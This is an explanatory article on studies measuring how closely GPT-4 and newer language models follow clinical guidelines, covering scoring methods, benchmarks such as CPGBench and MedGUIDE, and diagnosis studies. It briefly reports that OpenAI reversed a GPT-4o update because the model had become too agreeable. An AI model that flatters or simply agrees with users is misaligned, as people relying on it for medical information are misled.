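# How well GPT-4 follows clinical guidelines in diagnosis, treatment, surgery and prescribing

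## GPT-4, clinical guidelines and how agreement between them is scored

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers by predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and offered it to the public through its chatbot, ChatGPT. A clinical guideline is a document in which an expert body recommends how to diagnose or treat a condition. Soon after GPT-4 appeared, doctors and researchers began describing patients to it and comparing its answers with guidelines, or with what specialists had decided for the same patients. Their results differ widely. This is partly because they studied different medical problems and used different versions of the model, but a good deal of the difference comes from how each team measured agreement.

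### GPT-4 and its versions

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in public and licensed documents. It then tuned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of sample answers to make the model more likely to give answers people prefer. OpenAI did not disclose what was in the training data, so outsiders cannot tell which guidelines, or which editions of them, GPT-4 was trained on.

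GPT-4 generates its answer one token at a time rather than looking up a guideline. It calculates how probable every possible next token is, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In ordinary use the pick is partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. The same question can therefore get a firm recommendation one time and a hedged one the next, so careful researchers ask it more than once. In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) asked four newer models 26 yes/no questions about a dental treatment and collected 36 answers per question from each model over three days. Neither the day nor the time of day had a detectable effect on accuracy. That is reassuring about short-term drift, but three days is a short period, and yes/no questions leave little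 room for answers to vary.

Most of GPT-4's training text ends in September 2021, and the model does not learn from its conversations. On the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, a question bank for doctors, it scored 75%, well above the 53% scored by its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI's own report nonetheless describes GPT-4 as "not fully reliable" because it invents facts and makes reasoning errors. OpenAI also reports that the probability the model assigned to an answer matched fairly well how often such answers were right, but that the match became markedly worse after the human-feedback stage of training.

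ChatGPT is a product that has run on several models, so a paper that reports what "ChatGPT" recommended without giving a version may be about GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A version name can also cover more than one model. OpenAI sold developers at least three variants of GPT-4. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI also updated GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4, on April 25, 2025, and reversed the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable. Two teams that tested GPT-4o a week apart that spring may have tested different models.

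GPT-4 was released in ChatGPT on March 14, 2023 (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, 2023), and OpenAI replaced it there with GPT-4o on April 30, 2025. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled the API shutdown of GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5 for October 23, 2026, and both have since been removed from OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. A researcher who doubts a result from 2023 can probably no longer rerun the test on the same model.

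OpenAI is also retiring GPT-4's successors. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and leaves the API on January 14, 2027. GPT-5 became the default for logged-in users on August 7, 2025. It is the newest OpenAI model in many published medical comparisons, and it is due to leave the API on December 11, 2026. OpenAI's current leading model is GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026 together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Few patients who ask ChatGPT a question will reach Astra, because since October 2026 the ordinary chat window has run on GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and on the smaller GPT-6 Luna for everyone else.

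### What a guideline recommendation contains

Researchers usually score a single recommendation at a time. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) split 3,418 guidelines into 32,155 recommendations. For each one they recorded the context (the patients and the situation), action, goal, strength and level of evidence, along with the issuing body, date, country and medical specialty. A typical recommendation might read, "In adults with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and a raised risk of stroke, offer a drug that prevents clotting." Here the context is adults with atrial fibrillation and a raised risk of stroke, the action is offering the drug, and the unstated goal is to prevent a stroke.

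Many expert panels use the GRADE framework, in which they rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and then separately decide whether to recommend the action strongly or weakly. A strong recommendation means that almost every well-informed patient in that situation would want the action, while a weak one means that many would, but a good number would reasonably choose something else. Stronger recommendations usually rest on more certain evidence, but a panel may strongly recommend an action on low-certainty evidence when the patient would otherwise probably die. If answers are scored only on the action they name, one that turns "consider" into "must" can be marked correct even though it misstates the guideline.

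Expert bodies also publish consensus statements and position papers, which doctors often call guidelines but which rest on less systematic work. Tan and colleagues filtered these out of an initial 6,115 documents, leaving 4,792, and then dropped everything from before 2015.

Guidelines on the same disease differ, often for good reasons. Panels in different countries read much the same trials, but their populations have different risks, their health systems have different budgets, and they weigh benefit against harm differently. In 2017 the two main American heart associations lowered the threshold for high blood pressure to 130/80. Britain's guideline body, NICE, diagnoses it from 140/90 in the clinic. A patient who measures 134/84 therefore has high blood pressure under the American guideline but not the British one. If a question doesn't specify the country, a model can give a sound answer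 and still be marked wrong.

Recommendations also change as new trial results come out. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on preventive care, recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties with a raised risk of heart disease. In April 2022 it made this an individual choice and advised people aged 60 and over not to start. Most of GPT-4's training text is older than that change, so the model could reproduce the 2016 advice perfectly and still be marked wrong on any test written after 2022. The error would look like poor medical judgement even though it came from outdated training text.

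### Adherence and correct care

Guideline adherence is how closely an answer matches what the relevant guideline recommends for that patient. It is a proxy for correct care, but an imperfect one, because an answer can be wrong even though it follows the guideline, or right even though it doesn't.

Good doctors regularly depart from guidelines. For example, guidelines recommend a cholesterol-lowering statin after a heart attack, but a doctor may rightly stop it in a patient with only weeks to live because of cancer, since the benefit takes years to arrive. A second disease can make the recommended drug unsafe, and a patient who understands the choice may refuse surgery. When a recommendation is weak, guideline panels expect some patients to go without the treatment, so a model that followed every weak recommendation for every patient would get full marks for agreement but practise medicine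 badly.

An answer can also follow a guideline and still lead to poor care. It may correctly describe the guideline treatment for pneumonia when the patient has a clot in the lung. Or the guideline itself may lag behind the evidence, in which case an answer that agrees with it repeats its error.

Tan and colleagues argue that adherence most directly reflects a model's potential safety. This is reasonable for strong recommendations and uncomplicated patients, but less so as patients become older, sicker or more particular in their wishes. Adherence is still worth measuring because a doctor who departs from a guideline can normally point to a fact about the patient that justifies it, and graders can require the same of a model. If the model's answer leaves out a standard treatment without giving a reason, the omission is most likely an oversight.

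### The choices behind a score

Before scoring agreement, researchers have to decide what the model will read. Many use vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient prepared for the test. The writer of a vignette has already done part of a doctor's work by deciding which facts matter. Real medical records have contradictory notes, missing results and irrelevant history. Models would probably score lower on records, but vignette scores are little help in estimating how much lower. Instead of using either, Tan and colleagues had a language model write a conversation around each recommendation, and the models under test had to respond over several turns.

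The researchers then need a reference standard to score the answer against. A guideline is public and fixed, so two teams can check the same answer against it, but it has gaps where patients are unusual. Güngör Us and colleagues accepted this limit and asked only about rules that their source guideline states outright. A panel of experts can rule on any patient, though experts disagree and a different panel might have ruled otherwise. Some studies use the treatment that the patient's own doctors chose. This reflects real care, but it also brings in local habits, mistakes and unrecorded preferences, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

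The form of the answer matters as much. Of six earlier tests that Tan and colleagues list, the smallest has 10 true-or-false questions and the largest has 7,747 multiple-choice questions on 17 kinds of cancer, while others ask for free text. Guessing scores about 50% on a yes/no test, 25% on questions with four options, and close to nothing on open questions, so the same percentage means different things on different tests. Yes/no answers can also be wrong in two ways. In the dental study, a "yes" where the guideline says "no" could lead a dentist to try to save a tooth that can't be saved, while the opposite error could lead to unnecessarily drastic treatment. When Güngör Us and colleagues told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as an experienced specialist, its wrong "yes" answers stayed rare but its wrong "no" answers increased, a shift that average accuracy alone would not have shown.

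Free-text answers have their own version of the two errors. An error of omission is leaving out a test, drug or other action the patient needs, and an error of commission is recommending one the patient should not have.

Graders often rate free-text answers on a scale from one to five, so the adherence rate depends on which ratings count as adherent. Suppose 20 answers receive eight fives, eight fours and four threes. Adherence is 40% if only fives count and 80% if fours count too. The mean rating is 4.2 in either case, and any of the three figures could appear in an abstract as the main result.

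Finally, the score depends on how many chances the model gets. For a diagnosis, researchers may count only the first disease on the model's list, or give credit if the right one appears anywhere among five. For repeated runs, they may count the first answer, the best answer or only unanimous answers. If a model is right 60% of the time on a question and its runs are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of three runs is right, but only a 22% chance that all three are. OpenAI used a strict rule of this kind when it launched o3-pro in June 2025, crediting the model with a question only if it was right in all four attempts. The first-answer figure is the relevant one for a doctor who will ask once, and the unanimous figure is a measure of how far to trust that answer.

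### Precision, recall and F1

A treatment plan contains several actions, and calling the whole plan right or wrong throws information away. Researchers therefore often count actions. Consider an invented patient, a woman of 67 with pneumonia, confusion and low blood pressure, whose doctors suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The reference standard requires four actions:

- measure lactate in the blood, a sign of poor circulation
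- take blood cultures
- give a broad-spectrum antibiotic
- give fluid into a vein

The model proposes blood cultures, the antibiotic, the fluid, a CT scan of the head and an antiviral drug. Three of these five are on the list.

Precision is the share of the model's actions that were right, here 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the right actions that the model recommended, here 3/4, or 0.75. Errors of commission lower precision, and errors of omission lower recall. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

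F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it is used because it stays close to the lower of the two. If a guideline calls for ten actions and a model recommends one of them and nothing else, its precision is 1.0 and its recall is 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

F1 has a serious weakness in medicine because it gives every action the same weight. The model above left out the lactate test. If it had left out the antibiotic instead, its precision, recall and F1 would be the same, but the patient might have died. The NOHARM benchmark addresses this by grading errors on a scale of harm.

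The score also depends on how strictly the graders match actions. If they require the correct dose and the model's antibiotic dose is wrong, only two actions match. Precision then falls to 0.40, recall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.44 for the same answer. F1 scores from different studies are comparable only if the teams divide plans into actions in the same way, which they rarely do.

### Agreement between raters: Cohen's kappa

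All these counts depend on someone judging whether an answer followed the guideline. Most teams have two people rate the answers independently and report how well they agree. The percentage of answers on which both raters agree overstates their reliability when most answers fall into one category.

Suppose that two raters each judge 100 answers, each calls 90 of them adherent, and they agree on 90.

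| | Rater B: adherent | Rater B: not adherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: adherent | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: not adherent | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Now imagine that both had ignored the answers and handed out their 90 favourable verdicts at random. They would both have said "adherent" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both "not adherent" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters covered:

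kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The table shows why 0.44 is a fairer description than 90% agreement. Each rater found ten bad answers, but only five were the same. This poor agreement matters because bad answers are the ones that could hurt someone. If each rater had called half of the answers adherent and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

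By a widely used convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement, from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial, and above that as almost perfect. Güngör Us and colleagues report values above 0.81 for most of their comparisons, as one would hope with yes/no questions and a printed answer key. Tan and colleagues had far too many answers for people to read, so they used a language model to score them and checked its scores against clinicians' scores. Kappa was between 0.62 and 0.84, depending on the task. At the lower end, a fair number of individual scores must be open to dispute, even if the averages are reliable. For five-point scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a four against a five as a smaller disagreement than a one against a five.

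Kappa measures how much raters agree, not whether they are correct. Two raters who both rely on an outdated guideline can reach a kappa of 1 and both be wrong.

### What 25 questions can show

Small tests are common in this field. Tan and colleagues list one with 25 questions about diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. Suppose a model answers 20 of 25 questions correctly, or 80%. It might have scored higher or lower on a different 25, and a confidence interval measures that uncertainty. Here the 95% interval, calculated by a standard method (Wilson's), runs from 61% to 91%. The 95% means that if researchers repeatedly drew new sets of 25 questions and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate of correct answers. A score of 20 out of 25 is consistent with a model that gets two in five questions wrong and also with one that gets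 fewer than one in ten wrong.

A second model gets 23 of the 25 right, or 92%, with an interval from 75% to 98%, but this is weak evidence that it is better than the first. Even if it got right everything the first model did and three more questions, a question-by-question comparison would show a gap at least this large about one time in four if the models were equally good. A perfect score of 25 out of 25 would still be compatible with a true rate of 87%. With 250 questions, a result of 80% would have an interval from about 75% to 84%.

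Repeating the same questions doesn't make up for having few of them. Güngör Us and colleagues collected 3,744 answers, but to only 26 questions, which varied widely in difficulty. By their estimate, a question one standard deviation easier than average had about thirteen times the odds of being answered correctly. The team rightly used a statistical model that treats answers to the same question as related. When the models received no instruction about a role, Gemini's odds of agreeing with the guideline were 5.73 times those of GPT-5, with a 95% interval from 1.90 to 17.30. Gemini was probably better on such questions, but even with thousands of answers, the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether its odds were two or seventeen times as high.

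## Knowing a recommendation and applying it to a patient

### Early tests with direct questions

The simplest way to test whether a model knows a guideline is to turn its recommendations into questions and compare the answers with the originals. *Reliability of Medical Information Provided by ChatGPT* (Walker, Ghani and colleagues, 2023) did this soon after GPT-4's release with 25 recommendations, five each on gallstones, pancreatitis, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), pancreatic cancer and liver cancer. GPT-4's answers agreed with the guideline on 15 of the 25 (60%, with a 95% interval of about 41% to 77%). The team asked each question three times and got consistent answers, so a doctor who checked a wrong answer by asking again would probably have got the same error.

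Some of the faults the team described were in how GPT-4 prioritised treatments rather than in its facts. It listed radiotherapy for pancreatic cancer alongside surgery and chemotherapy, although radiotherapy has a limited and disputed role there. For liver cancer, it gave a numbered list that began with surgery and chemotherapy and ended with embolization (blocking the tumour's blood supply). Doctors would not normally consider the treatments in that order, and the choice depends on the stage of the cancer, which GPT-4 did not take into account.

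GPT-4's results on osteoarthritis are harder to interpret. In *Quantitative evaluation of GPT-4's performance on US and Chinese osteoarthritis treatment guideline*, Li, Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the 28 recommendations in a US guideline, which rates each one from one to four stars. They asked GPT-4 about the treatment and then how many stars the recommendation deserved. It gave the exact number for 13 of the 28 (46.4%). That figure measures how well GPT-4 guessed the strength of a recommendation, not whether it knew what the guideline recommends. The content of its answers averaged 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy.

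Even the 46.4% figure is doubtful. The same paper reports agreement of 67% for one-star recommendations, 100% for two stars, 83% for three and 75% for four. These rates are all above 46.4%, so they can't average to it. The team must have used two different rules for what counts as a match, or made a mistake.

There is no match rate for the Chinese guideline. The team asked GPT-4 the guideline's 15 questions in English and scored the answers against its 30 recommendations. Accuracy averaged between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, depending on the grade of the recommendation. Completeness fell from 2.9 out of 3 for the strongest recommendations to 2.1 for the weakest, so GPT-4 mostly left out less important advice. It also misquoted a third guideline, answering that US rheumatologists advise against acetaminophen (paracetamol) for osteoarthritis, although they still recommend it.

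### Newer models on direct questions

Some newer results are close to perfect. *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots' dietary advice for 36 invented patients with cirrhosis. Three reviewers scored each answer on seven items without knowing which chatbot had written it. ChatGPT got seven out of seven from every reviewer in all 36 cases. Claude averaged 6.97, DeepSeek 6.94 and Alibaba's Qwen 6.44.

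Qwen lost most of its marks on patients recovering from hepatic encephalopathy, confusion that occurs when the liver fails to clear toxins such as ammonia. Doctors used to restrict protein in these patients, but guidelines now advise against doing so routinely because it wastes muscle, and muscle helps clear ammonia. Eleven of Qwen's 36 answers contained a major error, and the reviewers thought eight could cause harm.

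ChatGPT's perfect score should be treated with some caution. The team asked for a daily protein intake, a pattern of meals, and foods to eat or avoid, so the prompt included much of what earned points on the checklist. A patient who types "what should I eat?" gives no such reminders. The team also turned on web search and extended reasoning where the sites offered them, used free accounts, and could not determine which model each site used. A score of 36 out of 36 is also compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

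The results were much worse on high blood pressure. In March 2025, Böyük, Karahan Gün and colleagues (2026), in *A Multidimensional Evaluation of Large Language Model Responses*, asked three models 75 questions about the 2024 European guideline. Two cardiologists judged GPT-4o accurate on 37 of them (49.3%), DeepSeek-V3 on 44 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 45, differences small enough to be due to chance. The guideline came out in August 2024, three months after GPT-4o's first release, and the cardiologists marked outdated blood pressure targets as errors. Some of the failures were therefore probably outdated advice rather than confused answers. The cardiologists also graded severely, failing two-thirds of GPT-4o's answers for bias or misinformation, including some they had passed as accurate.

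*Performance of large language models in urological decision support* (Tunçekin and Aktaş, 2026) also reports high scores. On 105 questions about urinary stones, "GPT-4" averaged 1.81 out of 2. No answer scored below 1, so about 85 answers followed the European guideline fully and about 20 followed it partly. GPT-4-turbo, Claude and Gemini scored about the same. But the two urologists scoring the answers agreed poorly before they settled their differences (kappa of about 0.3), and the scores in the abstract don't match the results table. It is also unclear which model answered as "GPT-4", because the team says it used public websites between June and September 2025, and OpenAI had removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT that April.

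How firm a recommendation is and how much has been written about it seem to explain much of the unevenness. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, could judge if evidence supported each of 2,581 recommendations from the American Heart Association. The model was right 94% of the time, and 115 of its errors concerned weak recommendations. A model that always said yes would also have done well, because evidence supports most of what a guideline recommends. On questions drawn from guidelines written as ordinary prose, accuracy fell to 56%, and to 32% where the right answer was no.

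Wang and Chen also tested GPT-5 on the conclusions of systematic reviews, which pool the available studies on a question. The age of a review made little difference, but accuracy rose from 59% for the least-cited reviews to 79% for the most-cited. One would expect this of a model trained on text, which should reproduce a finding more reliably the more often it appears in the literature.

Applying a guideline to a patient is harder than answering a direct question about it. In March 2024, Talyshinskii, Juliebø-Jones and colleagues gave GPT-4 eleven short vignettes of patients with urinary stones (*ChatGPT as a Clinical Decision Maker for Urolithiasis*). Every answer contained some correct guideline advice, but six left out parts of what the guideline calls for and eight included something incorrect. By contrast, they note, ChatGPT answered more than 95% of direct questions about stones properly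 in an earlier study. One vignette describes a woman of 33 who has passed her first stone and has a horseshoe kidney (two kidneys joined at the base). GPT-4 had to give her risk of recurrence, say whether a laboratory should analyse the stone, and list the urine tests she needs. It could know every rule involved and still fail to see that the horseshoe kidney changes which ones apply. Eleven vignettes are too few to show how large the difference is, and several contained three or four questions.

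### CPGBench

In March 2026 Tan and colleagues published CPGBench, which tests both knowing and applying recommendations on a far larger scale, using the same 32,155 guideline recommendations for each. The model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the benchmark's conversations, in which a doctor applies a recommendation to a patient.

For the recommendation on atrial fibrillation and clotting, a patient might describe an irregular heartbeat and ask what happens next, and the doctor would then suggest the drug. The team used this conversation in two ways:

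- **Detection.** The model under test reads the whole conversation, including the doctor's suggestion. It has to list any clinical recommendations it finds and give the title of the guideline each comes from.
- **Adherence.** The team removes the doctor's suggestion and everything after it. The model under test sees only the conversation up to the patient's last message, with no further instructions, and writes the next reply.

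GPT-4o then graded whether the original recommendation appeared in the list or the reply and, separately, whether the title was correct.

| Model | Detection | Correct title | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
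| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 4.2% | 37.3% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B (medical) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Every model detected far more recommendations than it gave. Tan and colleagues call this failure to apply known guidelines a "know-do" gap.

Detecting a recommendation is a weak test of knowledge, however, because the recommendation is already in the conversation, and a careful reader could often pick it out without having seen the guideline. Llama 3 8B, a small model, detected as many recommendations as GPT-5 but gave only a third as many. Naming the guideline's title is a better test of recall because the title doesn't appear in the conversation, and even GPT-5 failed at this seven times in ten.

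Adhering to a recommendation takes more than knowing it, because the model has to work out from what the patient has said which recommendation applies and then mention it in that reply. The gap between detecting recommendations and giving them was even wider for 6,632 recommendations where an omission or delay could lead to death or severe harm within hours or days. GPT-4o detected 89.6% of these and gave 39.4%, while GPT-5 detected 86.9% and gave 61.3%.

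A model's advice can also match a guideline it has not learned. Tan and colleagues read 20 cases in which GPT-4o had followed guidelines newer than the model. Some of the advice had carried over from earlier editions, and some was little more than ordinary courtesy, such as gently encouraging a reluctant gambler to seek help. In one case the guideline recommended a particular drug for an eye cancer, and the judge accepted GPT-4o's answer even though it mentioned only "immunotherapy".

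### Objections to CPGBench

The conversations are synthetic, but clinicians who reviewed 1,500 of them found nearly all at least partly suitable as a lead-in to the recommendation. About 55% earned only half marks for being clinically reasonable, often because the simulated doctor had skipped a risk or an alternative treatment. Real patients would also be vaguer and stray off topic more, which would probably lower adherence to the guidelines.

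A more serious objection is that a sound reply may omit the one recommendation that the judge is looking for. A good doctor might first ask about kidney function, or deal with something more urgent and leave the drug for later. Either reply would score zero. The human raters checked only whether the recommendation was present, so we don't know how many of GPT-4o's misses were clinically unacceptable. The scoring also doesn't penalize bad advice, which favors long replies because they are more likely to include the recommendation somewhere.

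The judge's kappa with human raters was 0.84 for detection, 0.70 for adherence and 0.62 for titles, but these figures cover only answers that the raters scored 0 or 1. The raters gave half a mark, for a partial match, to about 41% of the detection answers they checked and 44% of the adherence answers. The judge passed 80% of the partial matches in detection but only 43% of those in adherence.

This difference in scoring widens the gap. In the checked samples, the judge passed about 81% of detection answers and 59% of adherence answers. If partial matches had earned half a mark in both tasks, the figures would have been about 69% and 62%. The samples are only a rough guide, since their adherence rate was well above the benchmark's average of 42%, but they suggest that a good part of the know-do gap comes from the scoring. The comparison between models is more reliable. GPT-5 and GPT-4o answered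 the same conversations under the same judge, and longer replies probably don't explain all of the 21-point difference between them.

### AMEGA and MedGUIDE

AMEGA scores many parts of each answer, which avoids the problem of the single target. It has 20 patient cases with six to eight open questions each, for a total of 135 questions. According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, it checks the answers against 1,337 criteria, or about ten per question. An answer that names the right drug but omits a blood test can therefore get partial credit. AMEGA's weakness is that 20 cases are too few to represent 20 areas of medicine.

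*MedGUIDE*, by contrast, has many questions, each with a single right answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), a different team from the osteoarthritis one, built it from 55 decision trees in US cancer guidelines. Each branch depends on a fact about the patient, such as cancer stage or an earlier treatment, and each path ends in a recommended step. Language models wrote a patient case to fit each path, and the tree's recommended steps became the answer options. After filtering, 7,747 questions remained.

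GPT-4.1 scored highest of the 25 models tested, with 64.4%. OpenAI's o1 scored 62.4% and GPT-4o-mini 55.6%. The study did not include GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Models specialized in medicine did badly, with the 70-billion-parameter Meditron scoring 25.3%.

The questions vary in quality. In one published example, the vignette states that the plan is to start arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy, and the question then asks which consolidation therapy is appropriate, with arsenic trioxide as the correct answer. Another question asks whether to consider irradiating the whole lung, and the correct option is to consider it. GPT-4.1 wrongly recommended chemotherapy and palliative surgery for the patient, a 16-year-old boy whose lung tumours had disappeared. A medical student and five others from biology and public health rated a sample of questions for clinical quality, and none of them was listed as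 a practising doctor.

Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on MedGUIDE cases. Its accuracy on MedGUIDE, weighted toward questions with more options, reached 82.5, compared with 53.5 for the untrained model in the original study. On AMEGA, which was not used in training, their method scored only 22.3 out of 50. Skill at choosing the right branch from a list evidently carries over poorly to writing a full answer.

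Bhatt and Zitnik also point out that several paths may lead to the same decision. For example, British and Brazilian guidelines recommend different steps before the same blood test for chest pain. They add that a valid path may stop before it answers the question, for instance at a test when the doctor wants to know the treatment. A benchmark that accepts only one path will therefore mark down some good reasoning, though checking only the answer will reward some lucky guesses.

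### When the model has to ask

In all these tests, someone has already collected the facts about the patient. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with having the model question the patient. The models had the guideline in both conditions, so forgetting it could not explain their errors. With a complete summary of the patient, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75% of 7,458 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65% and GPT-5.4 in 63%. When the models had to ask for the facts one question at a time, the figures fell to 45%, 29% and 24%.

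Part of the fall occurred because GPT-5.4 and Gemini failed to complete about a quarter of the conversations in the required format. Claude completed 99% of them and still lost 30 points, so most of its errors must come from asking the wrong questions or misusing the replies.

A model can know the facts about a patient and still make mistakes in following a guideline's branches. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B read the patient's details and used ordinary program code to choose the branch. On cases from the same benchmark, agreement with the guideline's conclusion rose from 83% to 96%. In most of the cases it had previously got wrong, the model had evidently read the details correctly but chosen the wrong branch. On MedGUIDE, the same change improved the score by less than one point, partly because the rules could leave more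 than one option open.

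## Diagnosis and the choice of tests

When a patient has an unexplained symptom, a doctor lists the diseases that could cause it (the differential diagnosis), judges which is most likely, and orders tests to decide between them. Researchers can score a model on its first diagnosis, on whether the right disease appears anywhere in its list, or on the tests it orders. Most early studies of GPT-4 scored the diagnosis and the list, which are easier to score than the tests because a patient usually has one final diagnosis but doctors can reasonably use different tests to reach it.

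### How a right diagnosis can come with the wrong test

A test is useful if its result would change which disease looks most likely. Suppose a man has chest pain and breathlessness, and his doctor puts the probability of a clot in the lung at 60% and of pneumonia at 40%. The doctor could order a D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots. It is high in most patients with a clot, but also in many with pneumonia. If we invent rates of 95% and 80%, a high result gives:

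P(clot) = 0.60 × 0.95 / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.64

The probability has barely changed. Now suppose a CT scan of the lung arteries shows a clot in 90% of patients who have one and 5% of those who don't. A positive scan raises the probability to 96%, and a negative one lowers it to 14%.

A model that diagnosed a clot in the lung and ordered a D-dimer would identify the right disease but choose a nearly useless test. A program trained to predict text can easily make this mistake because medical writing often mentions D-dimer and clots together. To choose the scan instead, the model has to work out what each test would show for each disease it is considering. It can also easily list too many tests, which would expose the patient to extra expense, delays, radiation and false alarms.

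### GPT-4 and the diagnoses of hospital doctors

*Artificial intelligence in the medical field* (Gvajaia, Kutchava and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's diagnoses with those of physicians in 340 hospital cases from Tbilisi. GPT-4 first received each patient's history and physical examination findings, then laboratory results and written reports of scans and other investigations. At each stage it had to list five diagnoses in order of likelihood.

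When GPT-4 had only the history and examination, its first diagnosis matched the physician's in 60% of cases, and one of its five diagnoses matched in 86%. In about a quarter of cases, then, it listed the physician's diagnosis but ranked another above it. With test results, the match rates rose to 72% for the first diagnosis and 92% for the list of five. Kidney patients were among the hardest to diagnose without test results, with a match anywhere in the list in only 76% of cases, as one would expect in a specialty that relies on blood and urine tests.

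The physicians were the reference standard, so GPT-4 could match them but not beat them. The team did not measure how often a second doctor would have agreed with the first. They also picked only cases with a definite diagnosis, which excludes many of the patients doctors find hardest. But they removed results that would have given the answer away, such as the antibody test in a case of Lyme disease.

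GPT-4 did not choose the tests in this study. The 72% is its accuracy when reading results that doctors had already thought worth obtaining. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (2025) found a similar gain on 104 harder cases, again using tests the models had not chosen. The leading models' first diagnosis was right 40% to 42% of the time at presentation and 54% to 56% once they had basic laboratory and imaging results.

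### Two studies of ear, nose and throat patients

In October 2023, Lechien, Naunheim and colleagues gave GPT-4 the records of 100 outpatients in Belgium and asked it for diagnoses, the additional examinations it would use to reach them, and treatments (*Performance and Consistency of ChatGPT-4 Versus Otolaryngologists*, 2024). Two specialists scored each answer, using guidelines and consensus statements to decide what was appropriate.

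GPT-4's main diagnosis was correct in 62 patients, and its accuracy ranged from 38% in laryngology (the voice box and throat) to 86% in head and neck cases. The specialists rated the tests it chose "pertinent and necessary" in only 18 patients (8% to 31%, depending on the subspecialty) and gave its treatment the same rating in 25 (12% to 44%).

Part of the drop from 62 to 18 comes from the scoring. A diagnosis is a single answer, but GPT-4 proposed an average of 3.3 tests per patient, and one unnecessary test was enough to lose the top rating. If each test independently had a 60% chance of being justified, every test would be justified in only about 18% of the lists. In 27 patients, the tests were all relevant but not all necessary, which is wasteful but much less worrying than a wrong test.

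GPT-4 proposed at least one inadequate test for the other 55 patients, and the counts of individual tests suggest why. It proposed a CT scan of the neck for 42 patients, compared with 19 for the doctors, and blood tests for 21, compared with 10. But it proposed an assessment of voice quality for only 2 patients, compared with 16 for the doctors, and a measurement of airflow through the nose for 2, compared with 9. It proposed too many of the general tests that are common in medical writing and too few of the specialised tests that these patients needed. Lechien and colleagues compare it to "a virtual encyclopedia" that lists tests without selecting among them.

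The choice of test can matter a great deal for reflux into the throat, because the reflux isn't always acidic. GPT-4 tended to suggest measuring acidity, but detecting non-acidic reflux takes a more specialised test that also tracks the movement of fluid. GPT-4 went on to propose acid-suppressing drugs for six patients with alkaline reflux. Its marks for choosing tests are partly a matter of opinion, since some of the specialists accepted the acidity test and others didn't. GPT-4 may also have already had some of the test results when it chose, because the paper's abstract lists additional examinations among the information the team entered.

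A year later, *AI in clinical decision-making* (Maniaci, Hoch and colleagues, 2025) reported far better results for GPT-4 on 98 ear, nose and throat patients, using the same scoring instrument. The abstract gives 82% for correct diagnoses, 88% for appropriate tests and 80% for appropriate treatment, but the detailed results in the same paper look very different.

| GPT-4's answers | Lechien and colleagues | Maniaci and colleagues, detailed results | Maniaci and colleagues, abstract |
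|---|---|---|---|
| Correct main diagnosis | 62 | 61 | 82% |
| Tests pertinent and necessary | 18 | 17 | 88% |
| Treatment pertinent and necessary | 25 | 24 | 80% |

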